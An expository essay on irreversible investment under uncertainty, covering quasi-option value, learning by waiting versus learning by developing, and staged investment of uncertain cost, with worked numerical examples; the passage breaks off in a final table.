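# Active and passive learning in irreversible investment under uncertainty

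## Irreversible choices and the two ways information arrives

Irreversible investment under uncertainty is a topic in economics and decision theory. It concerns steps, such as damming a valley or building a factory, whose results are uncertain and impossible or too expensive to undo. The main question is whether to take the step now, take part of it, or wait for more information. The same question comes up in fisheries, in the release of new technologies, and in machines that learn by acting.

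Since the 1970s, economists have had a standard argument for delaying an irreversible decision. If better information is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses. This argument assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone acts, but often it arrives only if someone does. An oil company, for example, has to explore a seabed to learn how much oil lies under it. In such cases, a small trial may be worthwhile, provided that it is large enough to be informative, that any harm shows before it becomes permanent, and that the results can still improve a later decision.

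### What makes a step irreversible

In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) asked whether the consequences of a decision can be repaired, setting aside the sense in which every decision is irreversible because time runs only forward. A manufacturer who makes too much this month can hold the surplus as stock and make less next month, but building too large a plant is harder to correct because a specialised plant is hard to turn back into money. Yellowstone is their most telling example. If a legislature keeps the geysers as a park, it can later decide to use the steam for electricity. But generating electricity first would in time lower the underground pressure until the geysers stopped, and no technique could bring them back.

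A choice is irreversible if it is impossible or too costly to undo within the time that matters to the decision. A felled forest may grow back over several centuries, but that is too slow to matter to people deciding about it now. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) emphasize economic rather than physical irreversibility. An owner could convert a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but if the planner expects that conversion will never be profitable, permission to build the mill is effectively irreversible. They also point out that failing to act can be the irreversible step. A regulator who lets pollution continue may lose a lake's trout for good, whereas one who controls it and later regrets the expense can allow it again.

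Often nobody knows whether a step is irreversible. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, represented the planner's uncertainty as a probability that the change will prove permanent. As this probability rises, the best amount of development falls from the amount that would be right if the change were known to be reversible to the smaller amount that would be right if it were known to be permanent.

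### Beliefs and the value of information

A planner starts with a prior belief, which is a probability for each way the world might be. When news arrives, the planner updates this belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of getting that news if the possibility were true, then rescaling the results so they add up to one.

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to develop all of a valley. Development will later either earn 4 or lose 6, and she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected result is −1, so without more information she leaves the valley alone and gets 0. Suppose instead that she can first see a survey that is right eight times in ten. A favourable report raises the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected result of developing to 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, so she develops. An unfavourable report lowers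 the expected result to −4, so she leaves the valley alone. The two reports are equally likely, so with the survey she expects 1 instead of 0. That difference is the value of information, the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something instead of before.

A survey that was right only six times in ten would be worth nothing, because no report could improve her choice. Even a favourable report would raise the expected result only to 0, the same as leaving the valley alone. Fisher and Hanemann note that information loses its value when it does not change beliefs or when the planner is no longer free to act on it. An irreversible step removes the planner's freedom to act on later information.

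### The Arrow-Fisher-Henry model

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher turned this into an argument about wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a closely related analysis in the same year. Fisher and Hanemann's restatement in *Option Value* (1989) is the easiest to follow.

A planner controls a tract of wild land of size 1. She develops a share $d_1$ now and a further share $d_2$ later. Neither share can be negative, so development is irreversible, and together they cannot exceed 1. She knows the present benefits, $B_1(d_1)$. The later benefits, $B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)$, depend on the total developed area and on an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as the medical usefulness of the plants that grow there. Benefits are linear in the area developed, so her best choice in each period is to develop either all the remaining land or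 none of it.

If she will learn nothing before the second period, the most she can expect after starting with $d_1$ is

$$V^*(d_1) = B_1(d_1) + \max_{d_2} E[B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)].$$

If she will know $\theta$ by then, it is

$$\hat V(d_1) = B_1(d_1) + E[\max_{d_2} B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)].$$

Here $E$ is the average over everything she now thinks possible, and $\max$ means choosing the best $d_2$ still open to her. The expressions differ only in the order of these two operations. Without news she averages first and then chooses one action for every case, whereas with news she chooses the best action for each case and then averages. Once she has developed the whole tract, she has no choice left to make, so the order doesn't matter and $V^*(1)=\hat V(1)$.

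If she has preserved the tract, the order can matter a good deal. Quasi-option value is the size of the difference. In the notation of Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, it is

$$\hat V(0) - V^*(0),$$

the value of preserving with information to come, minus the value of preserving without it.

Developing the whole valley earns 0.5 now, on top of the later gain of 4 or loss of 6. There is no discounting, and the planner may develop in parts. Without information, developing now is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5, and preserving is worth 0. If she learns the truth by waiting, she develops later in the good case and never in the bad one, so preserving is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and the quasi-option value is 2. Developing part of the valley does not help her, because it teaches her nothing she would not learn by waiting. If she develops a share $d_1$ now, her expected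 payoff is 2 − 2.5$d_1$, so each tenth she develops lowers that payoff by 0.25.

With these numbers she preserves in either case, so the prospect of news raises her expected payoff but doesn't change her choice today. Larger early earnings would make that choice less obvious.

| Earned now by developing | Developing now is worth | Preserving is worth, no news | Preserving is worth, news to come | Best choice, no news | Best choice, news to come |
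|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | preserve | preserve |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | develop | preserve |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | develop | develop |

When early earnings are 1.5, a planner who ignores the information still to come develops a valley she should preserve. Arrow and Fisher thought of quasi-option value as a notional tax on development that would correct this mistake. A tax of 2 lowers the apparent value of developing from 0.5 to −1.5, so she preserves the valley.

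When early earnings are 3.5, developing now is right even though the quasi-option value is still 2. With news on the way, she should develop at once only if the early earnings exceed the chance of the bad case times its loss, here 0.5 × 6 = 3. The later gain of 4 doesn't affect the comparison, since in the good case she collects it whether she starts now or later. Waiting lets her avoid the bad case but means giving up the early earnings. Arrow and Fisher did not rule out irreversible steps. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, they wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against costs as usual.

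Quasi-option value is never negative in this model. A planner who will receive news can always ignore it, so the prospect of news cannot make preserving worth less. The average of the best outcomes is at least as large as the best of the averages, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. In 1984, the economist A. Myrick Freeman appeared to find that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann traced the disagreement to a confusion between quasi-option value and the net benefit of preserving, $\hat V(0)-\hat V(1)$, which can be negative. With early earnings of 3.5, for example, the net benefit is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

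Quasi-option value is the value of information on condition that the planner preserves. Fisher and Hanemann show that it is at least as large as the value of information for the whole decision. With early earnings of 1.5, the information raises her expected payoff from 0.5 to 2, a gain of 1.5. With early earnings of 3.5, she gains nothing because she develops regardless. The quasi-option value is 2 in both cases. A correct calculation of $\hat V(0)$ already includes quasi-option value, so adding it separately would count it twice.

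Fisher and Hanemann estimated the option value in a partly hypothetical case, a Mexican mountain tract that was home to a perennial wild relative of maize. They gave preservation a one-in-four chance of yielding any benefit and development a nine-in-ten chance. Expected later benefits were 763 million dollars for preservation and about 3.1 billion for development. The option value was still 328 million dollars, so the immediate benefits of development would have to exceed those of preservation by more than that amount to justify developing right away. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the distributions behind it are assumptions, but the example shows that the correction can be too large to ignore.

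### When expecting to learn favours caution

Economists call the tendency for expected learning to favour the more flexible choice the irreversibility effect. It holds in the model above, where the best choice is all or nothing, but it requires further conditions when the planner can choose any amount and benefits are not linear. Larry Epstein gave the standard condition in 1980. Let $J$ be the best expected payoff for a given first decision and given beliefs. If the slope of $J$ in the first decision is a concave function of beliefs, the prospect of better information lowers the first decision; if the slope is convex, it raises it. De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains why. A planner who expects to learn maximises what an uninformed planner would maximise, plus the value of the information. If that value falls as the first decision grows, she chooses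 a smaller first decision. Mäler proves the effect for concave benefits that add up separately across periods, and shows that it can reverse when the planner can undo development at a constant cost per unit. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) also modifies some of the all-or-nothing conclusions for continuous choices. Economists disagree about how much these failures matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think they are rare. The main economic exception they accept is a saver who strongly prefers steady consumption, and who may save less when she expects to learn about future returns.

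Acting and waiting may also both have irreversible consequences. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms mostly cannot recover what they invest but can usually delay investing it. This applies to pollution treatment plants as well as steel mills. In climate policy, emissions stay in the air for centuries, and money invested in cutting them cannot be recovered either. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a stylised version of this choice, in which waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate responds slowly, while early action is best if learning is slow and abrupt change may come soon.

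### Where the news comes from, and who counts on it

So far, information about the valley has arrived whatever the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Under dependent learning, only the project produces the information. Independent learning can still take money and effort. Botanists may have to pay to test a forest's plants for medicines, but the learning is independent of development because they can do it without clearing the forest. Learning about oil off the California coast is dependent, because someone has to drill to find out whether the rock holds commercial quantities. If the planner could learn about the valley only by developing it, waiting would reveal nothing and the quasi-option value of 2 would fall to zero.

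Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is about what development would destroy, but they treated this as an empirical question. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) agrees that the standard results need not hold when the amount learned depends on extraction. He adds that conservation may also produce the information, which would strengthen the case for keeping the resource.

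Both kinds of learning appear in current work. Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, study a firm that does not know the underlying growth rate of a project's profits and learns about it while waiting to invest. Tolonen-Weckström (2025), in *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem*, models an investor who can buy into a project in equal steps. The investor sees a noisy signal of the project's value whether or not they buy, but each purchase also reveals part of the project's hidden past, such as know-how or goodwill that public accounts omit.

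Whether the planner anticipates learning is a separate matter. A passive planner updates her beliefs after each result but chooses every action as if they would never change again. An active planner considers what she will learn from an action or, when information arrives regardless of what she does, how much freedom the action leaves her to use it. Fisher and Hanemann use terms from control theory, calling the passive policy "open-loop feedback" and the active one "closed-loop", and distinguish both from a plan fixed entirely at the start. A passive planner makes the same first choice as someone with a fixed plan and differs only later, when she responds to new information.

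Writers use "active" and "passive" for both distinctions, so "passive learning" may mean either information that arrives by itself or a planner's failure to count on it. The valley with early earnings of 1.5 shows the difference. Learning there is independent because the truth will emerge whatever the planner does. An active planner waits for it and expects 2, while a passive planner develops at once, expects 0.5, and learns the truth too late to use it.

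An oil company can show the opposite combination, learning only by drilling but not taking that learning into account when it decides whether to drill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has one rig, that each well costs 10 and returns 40 if the field holds oil, and that the company puts the chance of oil at 30 per cent. A well then has an expected profit of 2, and a passive company drills for that profit alone. The first well shows whether the field holds oil, and the company then continues or stops. At a 20 per cent chance of oil, the expected profit of a well is −2, so the same company doesn't drill and never learns whether the field holds oil. An active company would also count the profitable wells that could follow a strike when deciding whether to drill the first.

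## When development itself reveals its consequences

If a planner can learn about a valley only by developing part of it, waiting brings no knowledge. Miller and Lad (1984) pointed out in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* that this undermines the usual case for delay. Freeman (1984) independently made the same point in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, using a two-period model patterned on Arrow and Fisher's. All three concluded that the planner should develop at least a little.

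### The argument for a trial

The argument has five premises:

1. The planner cannot undo development, and she is unsure what it will bring.
2. She will decide again later about any land she has left, and knowing the truth could change that decision.
3. Only development can reveal the truth.
4. Developing part of the land is enough to reveal it, and she finds out before she decides again.
5. She expects to lose less on that part than she expects to gain from knowing.

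It follows that she should develop that part now instead of preserving everything.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed irreversible development and a later decision, so the disagreement is about the other three premises. Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, fully reveals the consequences of development. This makes the last premise easy to satisfy, because the planner can run a trial small enough to risk almost nothing without reducing the value of what she learns.

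In the valley, development earns 0.5 now and later either gains 4 or loses 6, with equal chances. Suppose that developing a share $s$ now will show which case holds before the planner decides about the rest. The trial earns 0.5$s$ at once. In the good case she goes on to develop everything and gains 4. In the bad case she stops, and loses 6 only on the share she has developed. Her expected payoff is

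$$0.5s + 0.5\times 4 - 0.5\times 6s = 2 - 2.5s.$$

The 2 is the expected value of her even chance of gaining 4. She expects to lose 2.5 on each unit of land in the trial, because that land earns 0.5 now but has an even chance of losing 6.

Without the trial, she learns nothing, never develops the valley and gets 0. The trial is better when 2 − 2.5$s$ is above 0, or $s$ is below 0.8, so she would risk almost four-fifths of the valley to learn the truth. The limit is so high because without the answer she would miss the gain of 4 even when development would bring it.

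Now suppose that waiting might also reveal the truth, with probability $q$. If the news comes, she again has an even chance of gaining 4. If it doesn't come, she leaves the valley alone, since developing blindly later has an expected result of −1. Waiting is therefore worth 2$q$, and the trial is better only when

$$2 - 2.5s > 2q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s < 0.8(1-q).$$

The largest trial worth running is proportional to $1 - q$, the chance that she would not learn the truth by waiting. She should risk less than 40 per cent of the valley at $q$ = 0.5, and less than 8 per cent at $q$ = 0.9. If she is certain to learn the truth by waiting, no trial is worthwhile, which is Arrow and Fisher's result.

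### Why Freeman's planner never chooses a medium-sized trial

Let the early earnings from developing the whole valley be $e$ instead of 0.5. If any trial reveals everything, a trial on a share $s$ is worth 2 + ($e$ − 3)$s$. This is linear in $s$, so the best trial is either the smallest or the largest possible. When $e$ is below 3, each further unit of land costs more than it earns and adds no information, so she wants the smallest trial. When $e$ is above 3, each further unit is profitable on average even though she could have waited for the answer before developing it, so she develops the whole valley. Preserving everything is worth 0 because the formula applies only if she runs a trial, and her expected payoff jumps to almost 2 as soon as she develops any land.

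In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) describe how Fisher and Hanemann adapted quasi-option value to this case. Fisher and Hanemann compared the smallest feasible development with and without news, rather than complete preservation with and without news. If that smallest share is $\varepsilon$ and early earnings are 0.5, the difference in the valley is 2 − 2$\varepsilon$, close to the original model's 2. Attanasi and Montesano object that an uninformed planner with linear benefits would develop everything or nothing, so the half of the comparison without news concerns a choice she would not make.

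A trial can also replace full development. With early earnings of 1.5, a planner who will learn nothing develops the whole valley and expects 0.5. If a tiny trial would fully reveal the consequences of development, she runs the trial instead and expects almost 2. Freeman's assumption gives a reason to develop something, but it also gives this planner a reason to leave nearly all of the valley undeveloped for now.

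### Fisher and Hanemann's reply

Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger if only development can supply the information, which they said "surely requires no algebra" to see. But they thought the practical importance of this point depended on the empirical questions of whether development really is the only source of the information and how much development is needed to obtain it.

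In their view, where the information comes from depends on what the planner is unsure of. If she doubts that a project will pay, as with offshore oil, she may have to start it to find out. But in many of the decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value, she is mainly unsure of the environmental costs, which scientists can usually study without the project. A proposal to build may prompt that research by arousing public interest, but the findings still come from the research, not the building.

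This reply is persuasive about what a forest contains, which botanists can study while it stands, but less so about how the forest will respond to a road or a mine. Fisher and Hanemann also supported their view with examples rather than a count of cases, so their claim that independent learning is "often" the more relevant concept is best read as a judgement about the decisions economists had studied.

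How much development it takes to learn the consequences depends on what Fisher and Hanemann call the information production function, the relation between how much the planner develops and how much she learns. Freeman's version has the most extreme diminishing returns possible, because she learns everything from developing the first patch of land. Fisher and Hanemann note that with less extreme diminishing returns, the best choice may be between the smallest trial and full development.

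The valley shows how much this matters. Suppose early earnings are 0.5, waiting reveals nothing, and developing a share $s$ gives the planner a chance $\pi(s)$ of learning the truth. Her expected payoff is

$$-0.5s + 2\,\pi(s)\,(1-s).$$

Each unit of land she develops now loses 0.5 on average, since it earns 0.5 at once and an expected −1 later. The remaining land is worth 2 per unit if she learns the truth and 0 if she does not. The table gives her best choice for four functions.

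| What development reveals | Best share to develop now | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any trial reveals everything | as small as possible | almost 2 |
| The chance of learning is the square root of the share | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| The chance of learning equals the share | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| Nothing below a share of 0.9, everything from there on | 0 | 0 |

The land, profits and odds are the same in every row. In the last row, only development can reveal its consequences, as Freeman assumed, but the planner should still develop nothing because she would have too little land left to use what she learned.

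### When waiting and developing can both teach

In practice, a planner may have both sources of information. Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, give the example of turning an unspoilt piece of land into a holiday village. Researchers can interview local people and study what tourists want before anyone builds. The planner also learns from each new building how residents feel about losing the landscape and how many visitors will come.

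Their model keeps Arrow and Fisher's two periods and linear benefits. If the planner develops a share $s$ now, her chance of knowing the truth before she decides again is

$$\pi = q + \lambda s.$$

Here $q$ is her chance of learning if she develops nothing, and $\lambda$ is the most that development can add to that chance, reached only if she develops everything. Since $\pi$ is a probability, $\lambda$ cannot exceed $1 - q$. She learns either the whole truth or nothing. Attanasi and Montesano derive the formula as an approximation to any smooth function for which the chance of learning is $q$ without development, and development adds nothing if $q$ is 1.

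They then separate the gains from the two sources. The *waiting value*, a term from their 2010 paper, is the expected payoff of the best plan when news may arrive by itself, minus the expected payoff of the best plan when no news will come. This is the value of information for the whole decision, and quasi-option value can exceed it.

The *testing value* is the expected gain from information that development itself may produce, beyond what would arrive anyway. It equals the value of the best plan when information can come from both sources, minus the value of the best plan when it can only arrive independently of development. Like quasi-option value, it is never negative.

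In the valley, her expected payoff from developing a share $s$ now is

$$(e-1)s + 2(q+\lambda s)(1-s).$$

If development teaches nothing, $\lambda$ is 0 and this is a straight line, so she develops everything or nothing. If development does teach, the formula contains a product. As she develops more, she is more likely to learn the truth but has less land on which to use it. Developing nothing gives her only the chance $q$, and developing everything leaves her nothing to decide. The product is often largest somewhere in between, which is why partial development can be best even though benefits are linear. The best share is

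$$s = \frac{e-1+2\lambda-2q}{4\lambda},$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

### How the chance of a trial can protect land

Attanasi and Montesano show that a planner who can learn by developing may develop less than one who cannot, even though the chance to learn seems like a reason to develop more. The table varies the chance of learning by waiting, with early earnings fixed at 1.5 and $\lambda$ at 0.5.

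| Chance $q$ of learning by waiting | Best choice if development teaches nothing | Best share to develop if it teaches | Waiting value | Testing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | develop all | 0.75 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | develop all | 0.55 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | preserve all | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | preserve all | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

At $q$ = 0.2, a planner who can learn only by waiting doesn't think it worthwhile to wait, so she develops the whole valley. If she can also learn from development, she develops 55 per cent at first and the rest later only if she learns that the good case holds. At $q$ = 0.3, she would leave the whole valley intact while she waited if waiting were her only way to learn, but she loses 45 per cent of it to trial development if she can also learn by developing.

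The testing value rises with $q$ in the upper half of the table, even though outside research and trials look like substitutes. A planner who develops everything cannot use outside news because she has no land left when it comes. A trial leaves her some land, so she can use news from either source. A higher $q$ therefore makes the trial more valuable without changing the value of full development. Once $q$ is above 0.25, she would wait rather than develop everything if she could not run a trial. The testing value then falls because a higher $q$ raises the value of waiting faster than the value of the trial.

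The table holds $\lambda$ fixed, though more outside research might leave less for development to add. The result doesn't depend on this assumption. If developing everything would always settle the question, $\lambda$ would equal 1 − $q$ and fall as $q$ rises, but the testing value would still rise, from 0.28 when $q$ is 0 to 0.35 when $q$ is 0.2.

The general conditions need three more symbols. Let $p$ be the probability that the truth favours development. Set the later gain from preserving, if the truth favours preservation, equal to 1. On that scale, $x$ is what the planner gives up now by preserving, and $y$ is what she gives up later by preserving if the truth favours development. If the expected later benefit of preserving is negative ($py$ > 1 − $p$), the possibility of learning by development leads to more preservation now exactly when

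$$q(1-p) < x < (q+\lambda)(1-p).$$

If the expected later benefit is positive ($py$ < 1 − $p$), the range is

$$1-p-(1-q)py < x < 1-p-(1-q-\lambda)py.$$

In both cases the early earnings must be high enough that she would not wait for outside news alone, and low enough that the two chances of learning together make it worth keeping some land. The valley falls under the second formula, so early earnings must lie between 1 + 2$q$ and 1 + 2$q$ + 2$\lambda$. With $q$ = 0.2 and $\lambda$ = 0.5, the range is 1.4 to 2.4. Above 2.4 she develops everything in any case. Between 0.4 and 1.4 she would have preserved the whole valley, but now she gives up at most half of it for a trial.

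Attanasi and Montesano show that the testing value always rises with $\lambda$. It rises with $q$ only where the trial saves land compared with learning by waiting alone, and falls with $q$ where the trial uses up land. In their 2010 paper, they claimed that it rises with $q$ wherever it is positive. They corrected this in the 2011 version, and the results for the valley are consistent with the correction.

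Compared with a planner who will learn nothing from either source, a planner with both sources is certain to preserve at least as much only if $q$ is at least as large as $\lambda$. Otherwise, the planner who can learn may preserve less, as the earlier table shows. With early earnings of 0.5, the planner who will learn nothing leaves the valley undeveloped, but one who can learn only by developing, with a chance equal to the share developed, develops 37.5 per cent of it.

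The effect can also occur when benefits are not linear. In one of Attanasi and Montesano's examples, the later benefit of preserving tapers off as the preserved area grows. The planner preserves none of the area if she cannot learn, 20 per cent if she can learn only by developing, about 33 per cent if she can learn only by waiting, and about 41 per cent if she can learn both ways.

They conclude that governments should take learning by development more seriously as a means of conservation where much outside research is already under way. I think this is right only for land that a government would otherwise develop completely. Where the research is already promising enough to justify waiting, more research is a reason to make any trial smaller. The model also assumes that a trial on a tenth of the land does a tenth of the damage, so it does not cover trials that cannot be made small.

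### Three cases where only development might tell

Fisher and Hanemann's example of a wild maize in Mexico is a clear counterexample to the premise that only development can reveal its consequences. The plant, which grows high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Jalisco, is perennial and immune to several major viruses that attack corn, so breeders might use it to improve the crop. Fisher and Hanemann point out that botanists found it through a deliberate search. A farmer who had planted the tract with a modern hybrid would have destroyed the plant and learned nothing about its value.

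Graham-Tomasi reasons similarly about tropical rainforest. People know the value of timber and farmland better than the value of a standing forest, and research with larger samples and better methods can narrow that gap. It is also uncertain how much clearing a species can survive. Attanasi and Montesano observe that cutting a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and that cutting a larger portion reveals more. Clearing is therefore a plausible source of information, but a poor one, because the planner learns most when she has already cleared much of what she wanted to protect. This is close to the last row of the table of information functions, where the information arrives too late to be useful.

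Shale gas is a harder case because the planner is unsure of both the profits and the environmental damage. Most shale is too impermeable to let gas flow to a well in commercial quantities, so a company may have to drill to find out whether a particular formation will be profitable. Attanasi and Montesano (2011) describe growing evidence from outside the project that fracturing the rock damages land and that using shale gas releases more greenhouse gases than using conventional gas. For a government deciding about a new field, the premise that development reveals its consequences is therefore plausible for the profits but much weaker for the damage. Their model doesn't separate the two, because a successful trial reveals both. A real test well might show within months that the gas flows but reveal very little about the damage. If the government took that result to settle both questions, it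 could go ahead on good news about profits alone.

The Pebble deposit in Alaska is among the world's largest and richest deposits of gold, copper and molybdenum, and the area also has a globally important salmon fishery. Early assessments of the risk to the fishery led the US Environmental Protection Agency to restrict the mine substantially in 2014. Regulators therefore learned something useful about the mine's dangers before it operated. But much uncertainty remained, and the dispute motivated the model in *Mining with Environmental Risk* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) of when a regulator should let a mine go ahead.

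Costello and Kolstad's argument for delay is stronger than the usual one. The economist Harold Hotelling showed that in an efficient market, the profit on a unit of an exhaustible resource rises over time at the discount rate. Delaying a mine that is only just worth opening therefore loses nothing, whereas delaying a dam by ten years loses ten years of benefits. When delay loses nothing, even a slight prospect of useful news can justify it. Costello and Kolstad illustrate this with a fable about a gold mine that would earn 50 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of doing 51 billion in damage. Knowing in advance whether the damage would occur would be worth just 0.01 billion, since it would prevent a net loss of 1 billion one time in a hundred. They still side with the adviser who recommends delay.

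This conclusion holds only if the regulator can learn about the damage while the mine stays closed. Studies of the rivers, the fish and the rock can help with some of this. But if the remaining doubt is about how this particular mine would affect the salmon over several decades, the regulator could wait thirty years and still have much the same beliefs. Opening a small mine first would help the regulator learn only if it harmed the fishery in the same way as a large one, and soon enough to stop further development.

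## Costs revealed by building and costs that change on their own

Firms that build nuclear power stations, aircraft or new drugs often know more about what the finished project will be worth than about what it will cost, and they cannot recover what they spend if the cost turns out too high. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates two reasons such costs are hard to predict. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will take, and only work on the project resolves it. Input cost uncertainty is about the prices of labour, land and materials, and about regulations that change how much of them the project needs. Prices and regulations change whether or not the firm is building.

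A firm therefore learns about technical difficulty by building (dependent learning) and about input costs even while it waits (independent learning). This makes technical uncertainty a reason to start early and input cost uncertainty a reason to wait.

### Two small projects

Pindyck illustrates technical uncertainty with a project whose first stage costs 1. There is an even chance that this stage will finish the job and an even chance that the firm will need a second stage costing 4. The finished project is worth 2.8. Finishing it has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so an ordinary calculation shows a loss of 0.2. But the firm doesn't have to finish. If it finds that it needs the second stage, it can stop and lose only the 1 it has spent. Starting is therefore worth

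$$-1 + 0.5\times 2.8 = 0.4.$$

Waiting would gain the firm nothing, because only building shows whether it needs the second stage. If an engineering study could settle this in advance, the firm would build only in the good case, and would expect 0.5 × (2.8 − 1) = 0.9 before paying for the study. It should prefer the study to building without one if the study costs less than 0.5, the amount it would otherwise expect to waste on an abandoned first stage. Pindyck mentions such studies but leaves them out of his model. Murto (2004), in *Valuing Options to Learn*, considers a firm that can pay to learn an unknown feature of a project whose value also fluctuates. That firm has to choose when to buy the information as well as when to invest.

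The firm also needs to be able to use what it learns. If the second stage cost 2 instead of 4, the firm would finish in either case, since it would pay another 2 to get 2.8. The first stage would still reveal the total cost, but this would not affect any decision.

For input cost uncertainty, Pindyck takes a project that is worth 3.2 and costs 3 today. Next period the cost will move to either 2 or 4, with equal chances, and stay there. Building now earns 0.2. If the firm waits, it builds only if the cost falls, and with no interest it expects

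$$0.5\times(3.2-2) = 0.6.$$

The firm should wait, even though building now is profitable. The case for waiting is stronger if costs tend to rise and fall with the stock market, because the firm should then discount future costs more heavily. At a discount rate of 25 per cent, waiting is worth 0.8.

### Funding a project stage by stage

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, had already shown that it can be right to begin a project that would lose money on average if the firm always finished it. They studied projects that a firm pays for in stages and can stop at any time, but that bring no benefit until every stage is complete. The main unknown in their model is the final benefit. Let $C$ be the expected cost of the remaining stages, $\mu$ the expected benefit, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures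 the remaining uncertainty. Each stage reveals more about the benefit, so $\mu$ moves up or down and $\sigma$ shrinks.

They assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution, that $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $C$, and that the firm can review the project continuously. It should then continue as long as

$$C \le E[\,Y \mid Y\ge\mu\,],$$

where $Y$ is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The right-hand side is the average of $Y$ over all values of at least $\mu$. It rises with $\sigma$, so the firm should accept a lower expected benefit when it has more left to learn.

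Suppose that the remaining stages will cost 10. If the firm had no uncertainty, it would continue only if the benefit were at least 10. With a standard deviation of 5, it should continue until the expected benefit falls below about 7.9, and with a standard deviation of 20, until it falls below about −10. A negative benefit means that the finished product would be worse than what the firm could use instead. The firm would never complete such a product, but it may pay for a few more stages in case it learns that the benefit is much higher than expected. In general, the cutoff falls below zero once the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost.

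Roberts and Weitzman also show that a firm that can choose the order of the stages should start with the ones that reveal the most for their cost. For example, aircraft makers can test small models in a wind tunnel, which removes a lot of uncertainty for a small part of the total cost. A trial can therefore be small if the cheap stages are also the informative ones. Pindyck reports that Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied Roberts and Weitzman's model to demonstration plants for synthetic fuels and found that learning about costs could justify building them.

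In Roberts and Weitzman's model, uncertainty about running costs does not affect the decision, because the firm learns nothing about the cost of the remaining stages from what it has spent so far. Pindyck's model deals with the case where the firm does learn about remaining costs from its spending.

### The critical cost

Let $V$ be the value of the finished project, which the firm knows, and $K$ the expected cost of finishing it. The firm chooses its rate of spending $I$, up to a maximum $k$. Over a short time $dt$, the expected remaining cost changes by

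$$dK = -I\,dt + \beta\sqrt{IK}\,dz + \gamma K\,dw.$$

The first term is ordinary progress, since each unit of spending lowers the remaining cost by one unit on average. The other two terms are noise, where $dz$ and $dw$ are independent random shocks that average zero, $\beta$ measures technical uncertainty, and $\gamma$ measures input cost uncertainty. Of these two, only the technical term contains $I$, so it vanishes when the firm stops spending, while the input cost term keeps changing the remaining cost.

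Let $F(K)$ be the value of the right to build. Pindyck shows that the firm should spend at the maximum rate if

$$-F'(K) + \tfrac12\beta^2 K F''(K) \ge 1,$$

and otherwise should not spend at all. The 1 on the right is the price of one more unit of work. On the left, $-F'(K)$ is the gain from bringing the project closer to completion, and the other term is the value of what the work teaches. That value is positive because the firm gains more from a fall in the expected cost than it loses from an equal rise, which it can escape by stopping.

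Input cost uncertainty affects this condition only through $F$, because spending has no effect on prices. The option to wait for prices to fall is valuable even when costs are high, so reducing the remaining cost by one unit may add less than one unit to the project's value.

The condition leads to a simple rule: invest while the expected remaining cost is below a critical cost, $K^*$. With technical uncertainty alone and no interest, the solution is

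$$F(K) = V-K+aK^{1+2/\beta^2}, \qquad K^*=\left(1+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\right)V.$$

If the firm had to finish the project, its expected gain would be $V-K$. The last term is the value of being able to stop, and the constant $a$ is set so that $F$ and its slope both reach zero at the critical cost $K^*$. For example, if $V$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 1, $K^*$ is 15. A project with an expected cost of 12 would lose 2 on average if the firm always finished it, but the right to stop is worth 2.56, so starting is worth 0.56.

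A $\beta$ of 1 is high, since it means the standard deviation of the total cost equals the expected cost. Pindyck regards standard deviations of 25 to 50 per cent of the expected cost as not unusual. At 50 per cent, the critical cost is only 1.2 times the project's value.

Input cost uncertainty has no such solution when the interest rate is zero, because the firm would lose nothing by waiting until the cost had fallen almost to zero. Pindyck therefore solves the general case numerically. The table gives critical costs for a project worth 10, with an interest rate of 5 per cent and a maximum spending rate of 2 a year. Here $\gamma$ is the standard deviation of the yearly proportional change in cost.

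| Technical uncertainty | $\gamma$ = 0 | $\gamma$ = 0.2 | $\gamma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
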